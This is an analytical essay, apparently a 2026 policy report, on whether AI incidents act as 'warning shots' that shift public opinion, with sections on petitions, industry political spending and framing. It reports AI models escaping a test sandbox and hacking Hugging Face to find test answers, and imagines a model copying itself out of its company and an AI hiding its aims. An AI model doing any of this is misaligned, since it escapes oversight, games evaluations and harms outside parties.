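|---|---|
| Sudden | Did the harm happen within hours or days? |
| Visible | Did most people hear about it quickly? |
| Identifiable victims | Can people name or picture someone who got hurt? |
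| Traceable to AI | Is it clear that an AI system caused the harm? |
| Blamed on someone | Do people hold a particular person or organization responsible? |
| Suggestive of worse | Do people take it as a sign of greater harm to come? |

An event can pass the first five tests without making people worry about catastrophe. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Her death was sudden and widely reported, and people could blame Uber or the employee at the wheel. But it suggested that self-driving cars might kill more pedestrians, not that AI might kill millions of people. The last test therefore has to be stricter for catastrophic risk. People must see the event as a sign that AI could cause mass death or escape human control.

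The tests also affect each other. A company that denies its system was responsible makes an event harder to trace and harder to blame on anyone. A named victim makes an event more visible, because journalists prefer to write about people.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know whose. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks, with the usual safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. They also got into four accounts on other services.

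This was a small case of loss of control. OpenAI had asked the models to attack only inside the test, but the models chose a real target themselves. Doing damage doesn't seem to have been the goal. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Birkland's definition requires the public and policymakers to learn of an event at virtually the same time, but the facts of this attack, which ran from July 9 to July 13, came out over six weeks. OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity, but Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that the company noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. People then had a month to decide how seriously to take the story before they learned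 how many agents had taken part. In late August METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face, rather than one or two, as Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reports.

Legislators responded within days. In a July 31 letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez asked OpenAI for a briefing and complained that it had apparently failed to detect the attack in real time. In a letter from his office, Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for hearings, a full investigation and federal rules. His office later called OpenAI's reply insufficient because the company still hadn't released its logs. On September 3, five state legislators described this and other recent incidents as "a warning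 shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They asked AI companies to agree on a slower pace of development that outsiders could verify.

Letters take a legislator very little effort, so they are weak evidence of political fear. The agreement between a Republican and a Democrat is more interesting. So is *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn't trust AI*, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner that conceded that "AI doomers" had a point about oversight.

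OpenAI shut down the most capable model involved, an internal prototype, and accepted slower research while it tightened its controls. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) expected its handling of the break-in to affect the price. But in the week that Axios called the break-in a warning shot, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pushing for a fast rollout of the company's latest model. The calls by company heads for slower development came in September.

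### Why the polls hardly moved

In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). When the same pollster asked again in late September, the figure was 53% (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this "little changed"). If each poll interviewed about 1,200 people, the margin of error on the difference between them is

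1.96 × √(2 × 0.5² ÷ 1,200) ≈ 4 points

The true change was therefore probably between a fall of 6 points and a rise of 2. The break-in could have made a small difference that the polls missed, but a large one is unlikely.

This question is a poor measure of fear of catastrophe, though, because someone could become afraid of losing control of AI and still expect it to be useful at work. Repeating a question about human survival would give a better comparison.

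Quinnipiac also asked in September whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so by themselves. Humans using AI worried more people, by 52% to 33%, even though hundreds of agents had attacked a company by themselves two months earlier.

Many people may not have known about the break-in. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservatives and liberals on July 28 and 29, and again in August. In the first round, participants heard that Elon Musk, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the break-in. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most participants had never heard of the incident,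 that many were horrified, and that the catastrophic risks no longer struck them as implausible.

These were small groups, and the firm was looking for messages that would build support for regulation. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the break-in may not deserve all the credit. But the result fits the polls if one separates two steps:

change in opinion = share who hear of the event × share of those who change their minds

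If 20% of the public hears about a break-in and a quarter of them change their minds, opinion moves by 5 points, which a pair of ordinary polls can barely detect. If 80% hear about it, opinion moves by 20 points. The real change would be smaller because some who hear about it will already agree, especially those who follow AI news.

The break-in received plenty of coverage. CBS interviewed Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, in early August, and CBS News published *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* more than a month later. But most people have no reason to use Hugging Face, and its name, which comes from an emoji, doesn't help people take the story seriously. Nobody lost savings or missed an operation because of the break-in, and the country was also at war with Iran.

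### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had encouraged him. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Trippenbach and colleagues link the news coverage to the rise in searches for "AI regulation". They also report that focus group participants repeatedly mentioned Raine and another teenager, Sewell Setzer, as examples of the worst that AI could do.

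Their explanation is that people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, and pay more attention to what they can relate to their own lives. Any parent can imagine losing a child. In their survey, taken before the lawsuit, 69% of parents worried about a child forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

| Test | Hugging Face, 2026 | Adam Raine, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Partly: the facts emerged over six weeks | Partly: the main coverage came months after his death |
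| Visible | Mainly to the industry and Washington | Yes |
| Identifiable victims | A company | A boy and his parents |
| Traceable to AI | Yes | Disputed |
| Blamed on someone | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Suggestive of catastrophe | Yes, to those who knew about it | No: it suggested more deaths like his |

Searches are good evidence of when people became curious, because nobody prompts them with a question. But they are easy to misread. Tools such as Google Trends typically report an index instead of a number of searches:

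index = 100 × (a term's share of all searches that week ÷ its highest weekly share)

Suppose "AI regulation" accounts for 1 in 10 million searches in an ordinary week and 50 in 10 million at its peak. The index sets the peak at 100, so the ordinary week scores 2, but even at the peak very few searches are for the term. The index also doesn't distinguish a worried mother from a lobbyist or an investor, and someone who looks up regulation may want less of it.

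The timing doesn't prove that Raine's death caused the increase either. American students looking up AI rules for essays when school starts in late August are unlikely to be the main reason, since searches had stayed near zero in earlier years. Other AI news that month could have contributed. Daily figures would help, since a jump within a day or two of the lawsuit would be hard to attribute to anything else.

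Even if the coverage caused the increase, it drew attention to AI in general, and searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. The Raine case is also hard to compare with the Hugging Face break-in, because the evidence on Raine comes mostly from searches and the evidence on the break-in from polls and focus groups.

### Does it take a deadly warning shot?

People who worry about an AI catastrophe disagree about whether governments will act before an AI system kills a lot of people. Some expect governments to do little until AI causes a disaster comparable to Chernobyl. A few hope for one, reasoning that a small disaster could prevent a larger one.

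Some evidence supports them. Engagious found that it needed a real incident to make catastrophic risk plausible, which it hadn't expected. A pollster interviewed by The Argument, a political magazine, compares AI to *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights. Overturning it was unpopular beforehand, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. People may give a pollster an opinion about a hypothetical event without having imagined living through it.

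The opposing view is that public concern depends more on information than on a disaster. Concern about AI has grown without one, and job losses, nonfatal incidents or public appeals such as *Pacing the Frontier* could draw more attention to it. On this view, Chernobyl is a poor comparison because most politicians weren't likely to die in a nuclear accident and could wait for one before acting, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too. If they understood this, they would treat AI like a possible war. Governments recognized the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one.

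That example supports only half of the argument. The first governments to understand nuclear weapons tried to build them. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish them, but they never agreed on terms. Officials who become convinced that AI is extremely powerful might conclude that their own country needs it first.

The best argument against waiting for a deadly accident is that nobody may recover from the first one. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a deadly accident that people can recover from and a 2% chance of one that they can't, and that both never happen in the same year. If governments do nothing until one of them happens, the chance that the irrecoverable accident comes first is

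2% ÷ (2% + 10%) ≈ 17%

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the risk could be worse than a simple ratio suggests, because an AI system that could hide its aims would have a reason to avoid small accidents that reveal them. A lack of warning shots might then falsely reassure people.

The "risk awareness moment" is a broader idea than the warning shot. It is the point after which the relevant people are worried enough to make extreme measures possible, though not certain. An accident, a book, a film or a slow accumulation of frightening results could bring it about. Different groups can reach this point at different times. The Hugging Face break-in probably brought some legislators and company heads closer to it, but not most of the public.

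The idea is more useful for describing change than for predicting it, because people recognize such a moment mainly by what becomes possible afterward. Even thoroughly alarmed officials could fail to act because they had too little time, thought the benefits justified the risk, or didn't trust a rival country to keep an agreement.

Governments limited CFCs without a deadly accident, so policy clearly doesn't require one. There is weaker evidence that a risk can become a mass political issue without one. The nuclear freeze campaign grew without a new disaster, but Americans had already seen photographs of Hiroshima. A vivid story might partly substitute for such memories, although the television film *The Day After* changed opinions about policy very little. A mass movement about AI catastrophe could form before any AI disaster, but that would be unusual.

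### How people explained the break-in away

An event that passes all six tests can still lead people to opposite conclusions. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* describes how some people dismissed OpenAI's disclosure as advertising for a powerful product. That suspicion is understandable, but Hugging Face had reported the attack before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved. Others objected that blaming the model excused the company.

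Platformer, a technology newsletter, answers critics who said the models had only done what people programmed them to do or reflected their training data. It argues that AI companies are responsible for their models and don't fully control them. This seems right, since a dog owner is responsible for a bite because the dog can bite without being told to.

People also used the break-in to argue for more AI. OpenAI wrote that security teams need advanced models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. Hugging Face had first tried to investigate with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work, so it switched to a Chinese model that anyone can download. Readers could conclude that safeguards hamper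 defenders, or that America needs better downloadable models than China's. Tech Policy Press treated the episode as a question of US–China competition. These are serious points about cybersecurity, but acting on them would speed up AI development just after an AI system had escaped its test.

### Three events that might happen

The tests give different results for three invented events.

| Test | Power failure | Sudden layoffs | Near miss known to experts |
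|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visible | Yes | Yes | No |
| Identifiable victims | Yes | Yes | No |
| Traceable to AI | Only after months | Disputed | Yes |
| Blamed on someone | Several organizations | Employers and AI companies | Only by insiders |
| Suggestive of catastrophe | Perhaps | No: more layoffs | Yes, to experts |

In the first, an AI agent that helps run a regional power grid makes a series of bad decisions during a heat wave. Four million people lose electricity for three days, dozens die, and the damage comes to $10 billion. Everyone would notice, but they might first suspect foreign hackers or the power company. When about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power in August 2003, the causes included failed alarm software at an Ohio utility and untrimmed trees. The official investigation didn't publish its final report until the following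 April. Congress later made reliability standards for the grid mandatory, which was sensible but had more to do with power companies than with software.

The company that made the AI agent could deny responsibility by saying that a human had approved each decision, and outsiders would need the company's logs to check this. It could also argue that a newer model wouldn't have made the mistake, and use the failure as a reason to replace old systems faster. For the event to raise concern about catastrophic risk, investigators would probably have to show quickly that the agent had ignored or worked around its instructions. If the agent had only misjudged demand, people could reasonably see the event as an ordinary engineering failure.

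In the second event, several banks and insurers dismiss 150,000 people in one month and say that AI can do their work. Victims would be easy to find in almost every town, but AI's role would be hard to establish. A company with falling sales may attribute its cuts to AI because that sounds better to investors, and a company that really is replacing people may not say so. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people rarely see the risk to their own jobs as political and often think it is up to them to retrain, though dismissals on this scale might change that attitude.

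Such layoffs could make AI a mass political issue without leading to much action on catastrophic risk. The Argument's polling suggests voters would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused the widespread problems they fear. The government could provide either without limiting the most dangerous AI systems, and might even want faster AI development to generate the economic growth to pay for it. Executives could also argue that companies in China would make the same layoffs anyway.

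The third event would provide the most evidence about loss of control but is the least likely to move the public. An AI company finds that a model has copied itself to a rented computer outside the company. Engineers delete the copy within six hours, and only they, a safety committee and a few officials hear about it. Some of the engineers are frightened, but their managers conclude that because the monitoring worked, the company can safely train a stronger model.

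The stuck valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 1977 was a similar near miss, and it did little to prepare the operators at Three Mile Island. Companies sometimes publish their near misses. The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, it described another model that had escaped its test environment and posted on a site for sharing computer code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. But a disclosure doesn't give the public a victim to picture, and the company chooses how to describe what happened.

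If a near miss stayed secret until an employee resigned and revealed it, the secrecy might alarm people more than the incident itself. The public would find out much more easily if the model had harmed an outsider. Hugging Face, for example, had its own security team and reasons to publish, so OpenAI wasn't the only company that could disclose what happened.

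## Who is pushing AI risk onto the agenda, and who is pushing back?

After the break-in at Hugging Face, the most prominent calls for slower AI development came from the companies developing it. By contrast, the chemical industry fought limits on CFCs for years before accepting them, and electric utilities never campaigned against their own reactors. But the AI industry is divided, and some of its investors and executives have put more than $100 million into a political network that favors light regulation.

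The people trying to influence the agenda have different things to offer, and each group lacks something important.

| Who | What they bring | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders: AI company heads and researchers | Technical authority | Independence, since most of them profit from AI |
| Campaign groups | Organization | Large memberships |
| Public figures: celebrities, clergy, broadcasters | An audience | Technical expertise |
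| State legislators | A venue | Power outside their own state |
| Industry donors | Money | Public sympathy |

### A call for a ban

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supported building it. The newsletter reported more than 50,000 signers within days, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists in the world.

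The statement included no test for whether either condition had been met. A government applying it would have to decide how many scientists make a consensus, and whether public support must be shown by a vote or a favorable poll would be enough.

The petition's main achievement was the range of its signers. The Future of Life Institute was pleased to have both Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and a former president of Ireland. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) led with Prince Harry and the rapper will.i.am, and noted that Silicon Valley had ignored the institute's 2023 request for a six-month pause.

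Celebrities can get a petition into the news for a day, but this one didn't make AI a priority for voters. In Gallup's polling that December, only 1% of Americans named technology as the country's top problem. Signing a petition also takes a few seconds, much less effort than attending a rally. The nuclear freeze rally in New York in June 1982 drew at least ten times as many people as signed this petition in its first days.

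### What 1,200 employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company employees published on July 28, 2026, made a much smaller request. It asked the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Its signers worried that AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress until nobody understood or controlled the results.

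The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers. He said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself, with a third party to check that every company complied. The statement also didn't specify what the tools would be or who would decide when to use them.

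akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. By August 2 it had 1,324, according to the programmer Willison (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names some of the most senior: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

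Most employees did not sign the open letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed. Those percentages probably understate support among those who know most about the risk, because the staff totals from LinkedIn include salespeople and lawyers. If a third of Anthropic's employees were researchers and all 546 of its signers were among them, about 29% of its researchers would have signed.

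Insiders had rarely spoken up in such numbers. The Hill reported in 2024 on a letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous. Signing that letter was risky because it accused the companies of silencing critics with confidentiality agreements. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Employees needed little courage to sign the petition once their companies had endorsed it.

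The signers also disagreed with each other. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately pacing AI might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanism voluntarily before the government stepped in.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, found the statement's wording far too soft. It opens by saying that a better future is possible but not guaranteed. Soares compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse and begin a joint statement by saying it could greatly improve commutes. thezvi replies that the vagueness was deliberate and worth it, because many of the signers would not have signed a blunter text.

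Both are probably right. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which TIME quoted in full, warned of extinction but asked for nothing specific. *Pacing the Frontier* made a specific request, which a legislator could act on more easily, but didn't mention extinction. Congressman Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey endorsed it within a week and also called for mandatory rules (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). A voter who read the petition quickly might not realize that lives were at stake.

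### Amodei's essay

In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Four days later Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. One reason he gave was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

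The essay proposes three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders see what a company is doing but does not by itself slow AI development.

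Elon Musk answered that "Dario is right". Altman also agreed and promised similar outside oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. But he later said pacing meant that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", not that it should stop. Outsiders can't easily check a promise like that, because only the company knows how fast it could otherwise go.

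By November, Amodei had turned the proposal into five principles for legislation, including required audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". The company heads and the 50,000 people who wanted superintelligence banned were therefore asking for different things, although news stories could easily present them as one movement.

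### Should anyone believe people who profit from AI?

When the head of an AI company warns about AI risk, the warning appears to damage the speaker's own interests, because it might frighten customers and investors and it invites regulation. Courts give extra weight to statements that damage the person making them, because people seldom say such things unless they believe them.

How much a listener should learn from the warning depends on how likely the executive would be to give it if there were no danger:

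odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it isn't)

A voter might think there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. She guesses that executives would give a warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The warning multiplies her odds by 6, raising her estimate to 60%. Her brother shares her 20% and 60% estimates, but he thinks frightening talk helps sell AI, so he guesses that executives would give the warning 50% of the time even if the danger weren't real. The warning multiplies his odds by 1.2, raising his estimate to 23%.

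Some critics say Amodei's call for an AI slowdown serves Anthropic's commercial interests. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) complains that when he asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning the AI race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market. A company in the lead loses less from a general slowdown than one trying to catch up. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that Amodei's fears conveniently crush the competition, though it grants that being "the ultimate insider" gives him credibility with his audience.

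A company can profit from a rule and still be right about the danger. DuPont supported international limits on CFCs partly because they would bind its European rivals, and CFCs were in fact destroying ozone. A view halfway between the voter's and her brother's may be about right for a statement like *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signers gave up little. Coxon's warning is stronger evidence of sincerity because it came with a resignation, as did the warning from the three engineers who left General Electric's nuclear division in 1976. But a sincere warning can still be wrong about when superintelligence will arrive or what it will do.

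Nolan quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, who thinks agreement among bitter rivals is a warning. Such agreement is some evidence, but rivals also readily agree on rules that suit them all.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, thinks the companies want regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the businesses they are supposed to restrain. In August he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. Kahn (2026) answers in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

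Sacks made a better argument after the September essay. He wrote that if the companies are frightened of their own unreleased models, they can stop building them without asking anyone: "Go ahead and pace the frontier. You are the ones setting it." If they refuse to stop until they get the regulations they prefer, he wrote, it will look like blackmail. Vice President JD Vance made a similar point about people who build Frankenstein and then ask the government for rules.

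The companies answer that none of them can slow the industry down alone. A company that stops loses customers and staff to its competitors, which keep developing more advanced models. Amodei adds that some agreements between competitors are legally difficult without government support. This is a good answer to the demand that Anthropic stop alone, but a weaker one for the industry as a whole, because three company heads had just agreed in public that they should all go slower. Each could have announced a specific limit that would apply if the other two matched it.

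Whether a law amounts to capture depends mostly on its details. Suppose an audit costs $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but a fifth of revenue for a start-up with $50 million. If the law applied only to the largest developers, the start-up would pay nothing, and the charge of capture would be much harder to sustain.

Voters seem to believe AI executives' warnings. Hashim and colleagues cite a September poll in which 60% of the electorate, and 65% of swing voters, thought that the executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". But voters can believe an executive about the danger and still distrust the executive's solution. Amodei acknowledges this distrust in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026), where he says people worry that companies or governments are "cooking up some new way to screw them over".

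### Campaigners and their allies

Independent campaigners don't have that problem, but there are few of them. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful systems. It organizes street protests. One of the better known, outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, drew about 60 people. ControlAI, based in London, concentrates on politicians. By December 2025 it had persuaded more than 100 members of the British Parliament to support binding rules on the most powerful AI. Lobbying is probably a better use of a small group's time than marching, since legislators can put questions to ministers.

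Neither group has anything like the nuclear freeze campaign's network of churches, unions and town meetings. The institutions that could supply one have mostly focused on other AI issues. Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical on protecting human beings in the age of AI reaches far more people than any petition, but it is not a campaign to regulate dangerous models. The AFL-CIO, the American labor federation that endorsed the freeze, has concentrated on jobs and employers' use of AI. More than 200 economists, researchers and executives issued a warning in July 2026, and CMS's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026) describes its subject as the economic consequences of AI.

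Conservatives such as Bannon and Beck have publicly backed the call for a ban, and they reach listeners whom scientists and Democratic politicians can't easily reach. But a broadcaster's audience doesn't become an organization until somebody holds meetings and gives listeners things to do.

State legislators are more useful to campaigners than publicity because they can pass laws. The September appeal by Bores and colleagues came from the lead sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California. Although they had just passed such laws, they turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They added that a voluntary agreement was no replacement for legislation.

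In October 2025, Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that two of them, Alex Bores of New York and Scott Wiener of California, had decided to run for Congress. By then the industry was raising money to stop candidates like them.

### The money

Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest super PAC, started in August 2025. A super PAC is an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the industry's super PACs aimed to punish lawmakers who pushed for state rules.

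Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run an investment firm, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports these figures and a total of $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, but OpenAI's president and Anthropic were funding opposite sides of an election.

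Nearly 30% of that total went into one Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost in June 2026.

The industry's opponents spent nearly twice as much as it did, so its money may not have decided the race. Even if Leading the Future did help defeat the candidate it opposed, the winner, Micah Lasher, had also co-sponsored the safety law and supported a moratorium on data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

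Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which helped organize *Pacing the Frontier*, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. He may be right, but little-known candidates often start in single digits and rise when their campaigns begin, and $15 million in support would help almost anyone. The figures don't show how much of Bores's rise came from the backlash.

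Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election. Nearly half of it supported Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost, and most of the rest went to safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by the AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won all their safe races, but that most of the super PACs' money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

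Backing candidates in safe seats can inflate a group's success rate. If a group backs 50 candidates, of whom 40 can't lose, and wins only 3 of the 10 close races, it can advertise a success rate of 86%. The losses are also hard to interpret. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, but Republicans were losing nearly everywhere that night.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes the industry groups as struggling to turn money into victories, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million. It may also have led a legislator who saw what happened to Bores to quietly drop a bill, an effect that election results wouldn't show. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, instead defied White House pressure to abandon an AI transparency bill, attacked AI money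 in his campaign, and won a June contest for the state Senate.

Besides the donors, millions of people with retirement savings may have reason to oppose a slowdown. Axios notes that about 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, so they could lose money if AI companies slowed down.

### Did the spending make AI more visible?

In Schattschneider's account of conflict, the side that is winning in private should keep the fight small. By that logic, Leading the Future made a mistake, because a $100 million fund attracts reporters. Axios concluded in June that the industry's spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters.

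The advertisements can't have done much of this. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, reports that the two networks had spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, with television and digital ads that largely avoided AI, so a viewer could have seen many of them without learning what the sponsors wanted. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the industry's super PACs changing tactics after a backlash from both parties.

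National polls show no sign of an effect either. The share of Americans naming technology in Gallup's surveys stayed below 0.5% from May to July, before and after the Bores primary. But a sample of 1,000 includes only two or three people from any one congressional district, so AI could have become widely discussed in Manhattan without noticeably changing that share.

A fair test would compare places where the groups spent heavily with similar places where they didn't:

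effect of spending = change where they spent − change elsewhere

If the share of voters naming AI rose from 1% to 4% in the first set of districts and from 1% to 3% in the second, the spending would account for at most 1 point. Even that could be too high, because the spenders chose districts where AI was already an issue. Bores, for example, had written an AI law before anyone spent money against him.

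Candidates could see the money, and it gave them somebody to blame. In 2023 the public had no obvious culprit, because the heads of the leading companies had signed the warning. By 2026 a politician could name billionaires who were paying to prevent regulation. Some groups now wanted to make AI itself the issue. Guardrails Alliance, which favors regulation, ran ads about candidates' positions on AI in four states, and Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, ran similar ads in Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania.

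Guardrails Alliance also backed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan. El-Sayed wanted a ban on superintelligence and called AI the most important issue of the election, though the reasons he gave were jobs and affordability. He also attacked his opponent for benefiting from Elon Musk's money. Musk had spent more than $400 million on the midterms, and he agreed with Amodei that AI should slow down.

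## Which ways of describing AI risk mobilize people?

Most researchers who test political messages would approve of El-Sayed's emphasis on jobs and affordability, because messages about extinction do badly against messages about other AI risks. It is much less clear whether voters angry about jobs will support measures that make a catastrophe less likely.

### Seven frames

A frame is a way of describing an issue that picks out a cause, a victim and a remedy. Seven frames are common in arguments about AI.

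| Frame | Victim | Culprit | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone | Companies racing to build superintelligence | A ban or an international pause |
| Loss of control | Whoever the AI system harms | The company that built it | Safety tests, incident reports, an off switch |
| Jobs | Workers and students | Employers and AI companies | Job guarantees, income support |
| Children | Teenagers and their parents | Chatbot companies | Age limits, parental controls, lawsuits |
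| Corporate power | Ordinary citizens | Billionaires and their lobbyists | Taxes, antitrust cases, limits on political money |
| National security | The country | Terrorists or a foreign rival | Export controls, or faster AI development |
| Local costs | A data center's neighbors | Developers and utilities | Zoning bans, separate electricity rates |

Extinction would kill everyone, so campaigners can't point to a particular victim, and they have no image like the hole in the ozone layer to use instead. Losing control of AI was just as abstract a risk until the break-in at Hugging Face.

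Fear for national security can lead people to support strict testing of AI if they worry about a terrorist using it to make a virus, but it may also make them want American companies to develop AI faster if they worry about China. Some conservative men in focus groups run by Engagious worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, though most of them supported a binding international agreement.

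Criticism of corporate power appeals to people well beyond the left. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the conservative Institute for Family Studies, tested statements on American voters. One of the two with the highest net agreement (the share who agree minus the share who disagree) described AI as "operating to install a rich and powerful elite". In *UK Compass*, a British study of opinion on AI, a former teacher in Lancashire made a similar complaint: "It’s for those people up there, it’s not for us."

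Campaigns that emphasized local costs won nearly every ballot measure on data centers in November 2026, and there is some experimental support for this framing. In an online experiment reported by Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation. The effect was about the same whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist.

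### The Seismic study

The best-known comparison of these frames comes from the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to demand safer AI. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of the respondents, 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, while only 31% felt confident that AI would benefit humanity (Trippenbach et al.).

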